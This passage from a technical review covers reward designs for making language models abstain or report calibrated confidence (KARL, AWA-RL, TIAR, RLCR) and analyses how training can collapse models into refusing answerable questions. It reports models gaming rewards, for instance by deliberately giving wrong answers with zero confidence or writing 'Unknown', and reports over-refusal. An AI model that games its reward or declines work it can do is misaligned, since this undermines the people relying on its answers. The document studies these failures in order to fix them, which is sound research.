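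### Rewarding abstention only when every attempt fails

Gao and colleagues' remedy, KARL, makes the reward for abstaining depend on the rest of the group:

| Does the group contain a right answer? | Right | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| No | – | 1 | −1 |

If any answer in the group is right, KARL treats the question as within the model's reach, and abstaining on it earns no more than a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues had tried something similar with fixed labels. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was right. Rewarding abstention on the marked questions lowered their score from 37.2 to 32.7, which they blame on labels that went out of date as the model learned. KARL instead judges each question from the model's current group of answers.

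This rule also changes the guessing threshold. Suppose the model samples G answers, its next attempt has a probability p of being right, and each of the other G − 1 outputs has a probability q of being a right answer. Abstaining earns 1 only if none of the others is right, which has a probability of (1 − q)^(G−1). Before normalisation, guessing has the higher expected reward when

$$p > (1-q)^{G-1}$$

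If G is 8 and the model always attempts the question, so that q = p, the threshold is about 0.20. With 16 outputs it falls to 0.13, because a larger group is more likely to include a lucky guess. If the model abstains half the time, the threshold for a group of 8 rises to 0.31, because fewer of the other outputs can be right. KARL therefore allows much riskier guesses than the fixed reward, whose threshold is 0.5. KARL's threshold also depends on the group size, which is unrelated to the harm an error causes.

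Training then takes place in two stages. In the first, half the questions use the right-or-wrong reward, under which groups with only wrong answers and abstentions can't push the model towards abstaining. The other half use the KARL reward, so that the model doesn't stop abstaining altogether. In the second stage, every question uses the KARL reward, and the model learns to abstain on questions it still gets wrong.

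Gao and colleagues varied the share of right-or-wrong questions in the first stage, with Llama on Natural Questions:

| Right-or-wrong share in stage one | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 42.4% | 22.1% | 35.5% |
| 50% | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| 75% | 39.3% | 13.7% | 47.0% |
| 100% | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0% |
| 50%, without stage two | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |

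The top row uses the KARL reward throughout, and its results are close to those of the fixed reward (34.9 per cent right and 11.5 per cent wrong), so most of the benefit seems to come from the first stage rather than the new reward. Combining the same first stage with the fixed reward would test this, but the researchers don't report doing so. At 100 per cent, the model stopped abstaining in the first stage and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

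The second stage is meant to turn errors into abstentions without losing right answers, but it removed 7.9 points of right answers along with 14.7 points of errors. That is a reasonable exchange, but the final model is still 13.6 points short of what the right-or-wrong reward achieved.

KARL improves on the fixed reward overall. If each wrong answer cancels out a right one, it scores higher in seven of eight comparisons, covering two models and four sets of questions. The clearest gain is on biomedical questions, which were not part of the training. There the fixed reward cut Llama's right answers from 55.8 to 39.0 per cent, while KARL raised them to 57.7 per cent and cut errors from 43.9 to 9.5 per cent. The exception is Qwen on Natural Questions. KARL scored 2.1 there, with 26.3 per cent right and 24.2 per cent wrong. The fixed reward scored 6.8 despite abstaining on 83 per cent of the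 questions, which suggests those abstentions were partly justified.

### Setting the reward by past success

Zhang and colleagues' remedy for search agents, AWA-RL, gives each question its own reward for refusing. They first train a model without any reward for refusing and measure how often it answers each training question correctly. If that success rate is p, the starting reward for refusing is

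$$1 - p^{\gamma}$$

where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. Any p below 0.05 counts as 0.05. A right answer still earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the reward for refusing is also the guessing threshold.

Suppose the success rate on a question is 0.3, so an attempt earns 0.3 on average. With γ at 1, refusing earns more, at 0.7. With γ at 0.2, the 0.3 in the refusal reward is replaced by 0.3^0.2, or about 0.79, so refusing earns only 0.21 and the model does better to try. Zhang and colleagues add γ because refusing takes far less effort than searching, and models drift towards refusing.

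Courage also helps with a weakness in the formula, which bases the reward for refusing on the past success rate, even though a search may succeed on one attempt after failing on most others. If that rate is 0.1 and γ is 1, refusing earns 0.9, so a model that has just found strong evidence and is 80 per cent sure should still refuse. With γ at 0.2, the threshold for answering falls to 0.37, so the model should answer.

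A further correction compares the share of refusals in each training batch with the share expected from the success rates. If the model refuses more often than expected, the reward for refusing falls towards −1. If it refuses less often, the reward rises towards 1. Suppose the expected share is 25 per cent and a question's starting reward is 0.21. If the model refuses half the batch, its refusal rate is a third of the way from 25 to 100 per cent, so the reward moves a third of the way from 0.21 to −1, which gives −0.19. If the model refuses only 12.5 per cent, the reward rises halfway to 1, which gives 0.61.

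This prevents a runaway increase in refusals, since refusing everything would earn the lowest possible reward. But a refusal reward of −0.19 is below the 0 for a wrong answer, so during a surge of refusals the model can earn more by inventing an answer than by responding "I don't know".

The next table shows results for the model with prior fine-tuning, averaged over three sets of questions that require several searches. The break-even column gives the past success rate at which answering and refusing earn the same reward before the batch correction.

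| Courage factor γ | Break-even success rate | Right | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 73.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% | 69.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 50.9% | 26.6% | 22.5% | 66.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| 0.125 | 0.19 | 54.5% | 33.0% | 12.5% | 62.8% |
| No reward for refusing | 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% |

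The factor controls how readily the model answers, and answering more readily brings more right answers and more errors. At 0.2, the setting that Zhang and colleagues prefer, the rate of right answers fell by 2.3 points and the error rate by 15.7. A fixed refusal reward of 0.2 gave nearly the same error rate, 27.3 per cent, but only 48.8 per cent right answers, about four points fewer than setting the reward by question. The advantage is smaller for more cautious models. With γ at 1, AWA-RL does only about a point better than a fixed reward would at the same error rate.

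The method also prevented the collapse in the model without prior fine-tuning. With γ at 0.2, that model refused 24.6 per cent of questions and answered 45.9 per cent correctly, down from 49.3 per cent correct when refusing earned nothing. Measuring past success requires training an extra model and making several attempts at every training question. The researchers tested only one model on one kind of task.

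Zhang and colleagues warn that the method could widen inequalities in access to information. Language models tend to know less about minority cultures, under-represented groups and topics covered mainly in less common languages. Lower success rates on these topics would raise the reward for refusing, so people who ask about them might keep getting "not enough information". A fixed reward would also lead to more refusals on these topics, because the model is wrong more often, but AWA-RL adds to this by requiring more confidence on those questions. The researchers did not measure this effect.

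### Adjusting the advantage directly

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep the rewards of 1, 0 and −1 but correct the advantages after normalisation. They add 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, where p is the share of attempts in the group that were right. This encourages abstention when fewer than half the attempts are right and discourages it when more than half are.

TIAR raises the advantage of abstentions after normalisation, because changing their reward would also change the group's mean and standard deviation. In a group with one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, the right answer's advantage is 1.89. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 would reduce this to 1.26, although right answers to hard questions are the ones most worth reinforcing. TIAR keeps the right answer's advantage at 1.89 and raises that of the abstentions from 0.38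 to 0.88.

The evidence that this helps is weak. Pan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 31 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable, and measured how closely its abstentions matched the questions that called for them. TIAR did better than the fixed reward on 17 of the 31. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would do at least that well about a third of the time. Average accuracy was 72.6 per cent for TIAR and 72.7 per cent for the fixed reward, and each figure comes from one training run.

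### How the newest models score

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test that deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues explain in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that an AI agent writes the factual questions from reliable sources and people review them. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that always abstains scores 0.

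In November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above 0 on AA-Omniscience, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in use since October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than these figures suggest.

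The leaders reach their scores in different ways. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, and its score of 46 means that it gets about 22 per cent wrong. It therefore gives a wrong answer about two thirds of the time when it doesn't give the right one. Artificial Analysis puts that rate at 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Together with Carbon's score, this implies that Carbon gets about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong and leaves most of the rest unanswered. Fable 5.1 would score higher than Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point.

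A model can also have a low rate of wrong answers because it knows very little and rarely answers. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1 per cent, in MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters. It is harder to do well on the combined score by rarely answering. That score now counts towards a prominent ranking, the company's overall index of model intelligence, which includes AA-Omniscience as one of its nine tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This partly meets Kalai and colleagues' call for a change in scoring.

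## Why gradient training can end in silence, and training confidence instead

Che and colleagues explain mathematically how training can lead a model to decline questions it could have learned to answer, as the models in the previous section did. They also show why the KL penalty, which is meant to keep a model near its starting behaviour, may not prevent this. They propose removing "I don't know" from training. The model answers every question and reports how confident it is, and software withholds low-confidence answers from the user.

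### Why the signal fades

Suppose a model answers a question with probability P and otherwise abstains. Training changes P through the log-odds of answering, v = ln(P/(1 − P)), which is 0 when P is 0.5 and about −4.6 when P is 0.01. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −L and an abstention scores 0. If an answer has probability q of being right, its average score is m = q − L(1 − q), and the model's average score on the question, including abstentions, is Pm.

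How hard training pushes on v depends on the gradient, the rate at which the average reward changes as v changes. The KL penalty has a gradient too, which depends on how far v has moved from its starting value v₀:

$$\frac{d}{dv}(Pm) = P(1-P)\,m, \qquad \frac{d\,\text{KL}}{dv} = P(1-P)\,(v - v_0)$$

Both contain the factor P(1 − P), which approaches 0 as the model stops answering. A model that almost never answers produces few answers whose rewards could change its behaviour. The KL penalty is an average over the model's current output, so it also depends on these rare answers.

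The table uses a penalty of 4.5, which sets the guessing threshold at 0.82, and a KL weight of 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*. The model starts out answering 88 per cent of the time. Its chance of being right is 25 per cent for the hard question and 95 per cent for the easy one. Positive numbers mean that training pushes the model towards answering.

| | P = 0.5 | P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Common factor P(1 − P) | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
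| Push from the reward, hard question | −0.78 | −0.031 |
| Push from the reward, easy question | 0.18 | 0.0072 |
| Pull from the KL penalty | 0.020 | 0.0026 |

As P falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the push towards answering the easy question weakens 25-fold. The KL pull weakens only about eightfold, because v has moved further from its starting value by then, but the pull was small to begin with.

The common factor is just as small when P is 0.99, so a model that nearly always answers gets equally little signal to abstain. This fits Jha and colleagues' finding that Granite learned to abstain on mathematics problems only after fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know".

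### Three conditions for a collapse

If every question had its own separate log-odds, even a weak push towards answering would eventually lead the model to answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones, as the reward intends. Che and colleagues show that the models they analyse collapse into silence only when three conditions all hold.

Answering everything must lose points on average. If the model's average accuracy is 40 per cent, this happens when the penalty is above 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. At 80 per cent accuracy, the penalty has to be above 4.

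The questions must also share parameters, and the decision to answer has to depend on a common internal signal with a limited range, so that training can't quickly separate easy questions from hard ones. Lowering the probability of answering hard questions then lowers it for easy ones as well.

Finally, abstaining must be an action that the model can choose during training. If it has to answer every time, P can't fall.

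Suppose four in five training questions are like the hard one in the table and the rest are like the easy one. An answer then earns −2.36 on average. If the model starts with the same probability of answering every question, the combined push from all the questions is strongly towards silence, and the model stops answering the easy ones too. The KL penalty would balance that push only when P had fallen to about 10⁻²⁵.

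### Why the average reward still rises

In this example, the average reward is −2.07 at the start, when the model answers 88 per cent of the questions. It rises to −1.18 when P is 0.5 and to −0.02 when P is 0.01. The best policy, answering only the easy questions, would earn 0.145. Complete silence therefore achieves 93 per cent of the available improvement, and a developer who watched only the reward curve would think training was going well. The developer could see the problem by also plotting coverage.

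The KL penalty for always abstaining is also small. If a model initially abstains 12 per cent of the time, training it to always abstain gives a divergence from the initial model of ln(1/0.12), or 2.12. Multiplying this by the penalty coefficient of 0.04 gives a deduction of 0.085, compared with a gain in reward of 2.07.

Che and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. The model can recover because it slowly learns to tell the questions apart, but this can take extremely long. Their full proof covers a small decision rule with four parameters. They extend parts of it to models that generate text, but their results still don't cover ordinary language models, which use the same parameters for answers and refusals.

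Measuring the KL divergence in the opposite direction, over text sampled from the starting model, would help. The starting model answers often, so the penalty would keep its full strength even as the trained model stopped answering. In the example, the penalty would stop P from falling below about 1.5 per cent.

### When answers become rare, every penalty becomes 1

Group normalisation adds another problem. Suppose GRPO samples eight outputs for a question and seven are abstentions. The remaining output gets an advantage of √7, or 2.65, if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. As with any group that has only two reward values, the size of the penalty cancels out. In a group of G outputs with a single answer, the average advantage of that answer is

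$$q\sqrt{G-1} - (1-q)\sqrt{G-1} = (2q-1)\sqrt{G-1}$$

This is positive when q is above 0.5, so the threshold is one half whatever the penalty. With a penalty of 4.5, an answer that is 70 per cent likely to be right scores −0.65 on average, so the model should withhold it. But the answer's average advantage is 1.06, so training encourages the model to give it.

Conversely, when the designed threshold is below one half, training can discourage rare answers that the reward was meant to encourage. This may have happened with the search agent in the previous section.

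The effect applies when P is well below 1/G. Che and colleagues tested it by training only a four-parameter decision rule, using a language model's internal signal and answers they had already graded. When answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 all had the same effect, as predicted. The common remedy of discarding groups in which every output abstains and sampling new ones doesn't help, because it makes the model change more per training step but not per sampled output.

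### The collapse in a language model

Che and colleagues then trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short trivia questions. They chose 80 per cent of the questions to be hard for the model (15 to 35 per cent accuracy) and 20 per cent to be easy (at least 90 per cent accuracy). The first token had to be a symbol for either answering or refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly. They did not use group normalisation in these runs, so it can't have caused the result.

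In all three runs, the median probability of answering on 500 easy questions kept out of training fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was below 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer these questions, it still got 94 to 97 per cent right.

The three control runs had no reward signal from the hard questions but were otherwise the same, including the KL penalty. In all three, the median on the easy questions stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions made the model go silent on the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was 0 and the KL gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the reward gradient in a control run had a size of 108.

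A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps, although this model started out answering fewer of the easy questions, only about half. It stayed nearly silent for about 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. A developer might well have stopped training long before then. After the recovery, the median probability of answering was 1.0 but the mean was only 0.65, so many easy questions remained unanswered. The control run reached a median of 0.93 within ten steps.

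### Why other models kept answering

Wei and colleagues and Pan and colleagues trained models with similar rewards and did not see a complete collapse. Che and colleagues point out that both groups used a penalty of 1, which already set the intended threshold at one half, so group normalisation could not move it. They also suggest that curated questions or retrieved documents may have given answering a positive average reward, in which case the first condition would not hold.

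The second explanation does not fit all the results. Before training, Wei and colleagues' Llama model gave more wrong answers than right ones when it had no documents. If the training questions were about as hard as the test, answering everything would have lost points. Yet the trained model still answered about half the questions, so collapse is not inevitable when answering loses points on average. The model may have avoided collapse, as the theory allows, because its internal signal distinguished likely right answers from likely wrong ones well enough.

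The two logic-puzzle models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with the largest penalties seem to fit the theory more closely. One nearly stopped answering before it recovered, and the other never recovered.

Che and colleagues tested one family of models on short trivia questions, with a mixture chosen to meet their conditions. They gave the model a single designated place to refuse, so they did not test refusals in free-form text, where a model can decline in many ways and at any point. The speed of the collapse also depends on the size of the training steps, so it may take more or fewer than ten steps for other developers.

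### Always answer, and report a confidence

In the alternative, the model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the report earns

$$1 - (Y - c)^2$$

This is the Brier rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. Reporting the true probability always gives the highest average score. If an answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right, reporting 0.8 scores 0.84 on average, reporting 1 scores 0.80 and reporting 0.5 scores 0.75.

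The gradient with respect to the reported confidence c is 2(q − c), where q is the true probability. If c is 0.01 and q is 0.95, the gradient is 1.88, so training strongly raises a report that is far too low. No factor of P(1 − P) weakens the gradient, because the model reports a confidence every time. Abstention happens only in use, when the software hides answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. Developers can change the threshold without retraining the model.

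The Brier rule isn't enough on its own, because a deliberately wrong answer with a reported confidence of 0 earns the full point, more than an honest attempt at a difficult question. The reward therefore needs a bonus for correctness. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduce Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which gives correctness and the Brier rule equal weight. Che and colleagues give correctness twice the weight.

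The table shows the average reward when the stated confidence is accurate. It leaves out the constant 1 in the Brier rule, which doesn't affect the comparison.

| Reward | Never right | 20% likely to be right | 50% likely | 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier rule only | 0 | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier rule | 0 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Correctness plus the Brier rule | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
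| Twice correctness plus the Brier rule | 0 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 1.44 |

In the second row, the model earns more by giving a wrong answer on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below one half. With equal weights, a better answer always earns more, but the incentive to improve is weak on very hard questions. Raising accuracy from 5 to 10 per cent adds only 0.0075 to the reward, compared with 0.0575 when correctness counts double. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more than equal weight for this reason.

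Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models do exploit a badly chosen weight. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of questions. With the Brier rule alone, accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four. When the Brier rule was doubled, accuracy fell to nearly zero on one of the two sets of mathematics problems and hardly changed on the other. On questions with some source documents removed, it fell from 63 to 53 per cent for the easiest and from 21 to 10 per cent for the hardest. The model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, so a model can stop answering even without an abstain action. With equal weights, accuracy on the questions with missing documents stayed close to its level under a right-or-wrong reward.

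### What confidence training achieved

Che and colleagues trained the same models on the same mixture with the confidence reward. Over three runs of the small model, coverage rose from 47 per cent to about 80 per cent and accuracy from 43 to 69 per cent. The large model, trained once, ended with 98 per cent coverage and 94 per cent accuracy. However, a simple readout of the model's internal state supplied the confidence before the model answered, so these runs don't show whether a model can learn to state its confidence in words.

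Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to state its confidence. Each training question required facts from two documents, and one or both were missing in two thirds of cases. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The ranking score is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last three columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

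| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets | Ranking, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

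RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point and made the stated confidence far more reliable. On unfamiliar questions, though, stated confidence was off by an average of 21 percentage points, so showing only answers with confidence above 0.8 would not ensure that 80 per cent of them were right. On mathematics, the second model matched RLCR's calibration and ranked answers better (0.78 against 0.67), but it requires running two large models.

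Training for accuracy and for calibration can also conflict. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the two gradients point in partly opposite directions while a model is overconfident. The best final model is still accurate and well calibrated. RLCR loses only a little accuracy, which suggests that the conflict need not be serious.

### One report for every threshold

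Wu and colleagues, whose models had ignored the thresholds stated in their prompts, arrived at the same reward as RLCR by another route. They start from the limited reward described earlier, which gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining at threshold t. The model reports a confidence c, and the system counts this as an answer at every threshold up to c and as an abstention at every higher one. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward for a right answer is

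$$\int_0^c 1\,dt + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2c - c^2 = 1 - (1-c)^2$$

and for a wrong one it is −c². A single report therefore tells the system what to do at every threshold, so the prompt no longer has to state one.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. On 100 new, very hard problems, it got 39.5 per cent right, compared with 36.1 per cent for a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. Its ranking score was 0.90, compared with 0.79 for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.71 for GPT-5, which had not had this training.

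The results were much weaker on SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts. The model got only 5.8 per cent of the questions right. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, it chose correctly between showing and withholding its answer on 54 per cent of the questions, while withholding every answer would have been correct on 94 per cent. Even if it withheld all its right answers, it must have shown wrong answers to at least 40 per cent of the questions. Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers to new subjects. The ranking score of 0.70 partly supports this, but the model's confidence figures were still far too high.

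### Flagging single claims

The same method can mark doubtful parts of an answer. The model writes a solution in steps and gives each step its own confidence, and the interface highlights any step whose confidence is below the user's threshold. Wu and colleagues keep the text of doubtful steps because later steps often depend on them, and replacing one with "I don't know" would make the solution incoherent.

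Only the final answer could be checked in training, so they combined the step confidences into one number and scored that. One version multiplied them and another took the lowest. Suppose a wrong solution has ten steps, each with a confidence of 0.8. Their product is 0.11, which is suitably low for a wrong solution, even though the confidence in each step is fairly high. To get the same number from the lowest value, at least one step must have a confidence of 0.11, so this version encourages the model to identify its weakest step.

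GPT-5 judged whether each step was correct. The ranking score for steps was 0.62 before training, 0.74 with the product and 0.79 with the lowest value. At a threshold of 0.5, the lowest-value version flagged or accepted 62 per cent of steps correctly, compared with 54 per cent for never flagging any. Training on final answers alone therefore gives some information about where the errors are, but many of the flags would mislead a reader.

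### Confidence values the model rarely states

The gradient for the reported confidence lacks the factor P(1 − P) only if that confidence is a number that training can adjust directly. When the model writes its confidence as text, it samples one of several possible values, and a value it rarely samples gets little training signal.

Suppose a model states its confidence as either 0.9 or 0.3, and the true probability is 0.3. Writing 0.3 earns 0.36 more on average under the Brier rule. If the model writes 0.3 half the time, the gradient towards it is 0.25 × 0.36, or 0.09. If it writes 0.3 only 1 per cent of the time, the gradient is 0.0099 × 0.36, or about 0.0036, which is 25 times smaller. The gradient towards answering shrank by the same factor. This does less harm here because the model keeps answering and getting rewards for correct answers, but its confidence can stay too high.

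Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found this problem in practice. Three recent models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 per cent of their responses. After RLCR training, one of them, Qwen3-8B, still used only a few high values. Its accuracy was 39 per cent lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10 per cent lower.

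As with placeholders, the remedy is to fine-tune the model first. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples with an equal number of responses at each confidence level, then applied RLCR. Calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects, and accuracy rose by nearly two points on both.

### Placeholders inside an answer

Che and colleagues studied only abstention on whole questions, so extending their argument to placeholders is an inference. Two of their conditions plainly hold for placeholders. A placeholder is an action, a single token that the model can choose, and the same parameters determine that choice at every position in the code.

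The remaining condition, that writing concrete text loses points on average, is probably false for code completion as a whole. Most tokens are easy to predict, and a wrong value loses much less under the APC reward than under a penalty of 4.5. None of the published models left a placeholder in the ordinary completion test, so there is no sign of a general collapse.

It is easier to imagine a narrower collapse, in which the model learns to leave a placeholder for every numerical constant, including the predictable ones. This could happen if the model's internal signal doesn't distinguish between numerical constants and most constants in the training data are business decisions, like the shop's discount. Testing for this would require measuring coverage separately for each kind of value.

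To train confidence instead, the model would write a value everywhere and attach a confidence to each one, and the editor would show a placeholder when the confidence is too low. Code has an advantage over the mathematical solutions that Wu and colleagues used, because the developer's final version can show which values were wrong. But later code may depend on the hidden value. If the model guesses `get_rate(user)` for the discount and calls the same function two lines later, hiding the first call leaves the guess in the second.

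*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) avoids that difficulty by ending the answer early. A small network reads the model's internal state at each token and predicts whether the final answer will be right, and the system stops when the prediction falls below a threshold. On a set of olympiad problems, the model Phi-3 got 16 per cent right when it answered everything. When the system withheld 90 per cent of the answers, 64 per cent of the rest were right, compared with 34 per cent for other methods. But stopping early also loses the predictable code after the gap, which a placeholder would keep. The prediction may also fail to locate the error. Wu and colleagues found that such a prediction fell when a contradiction appeared, rather than at the earlier mistake that caused it.
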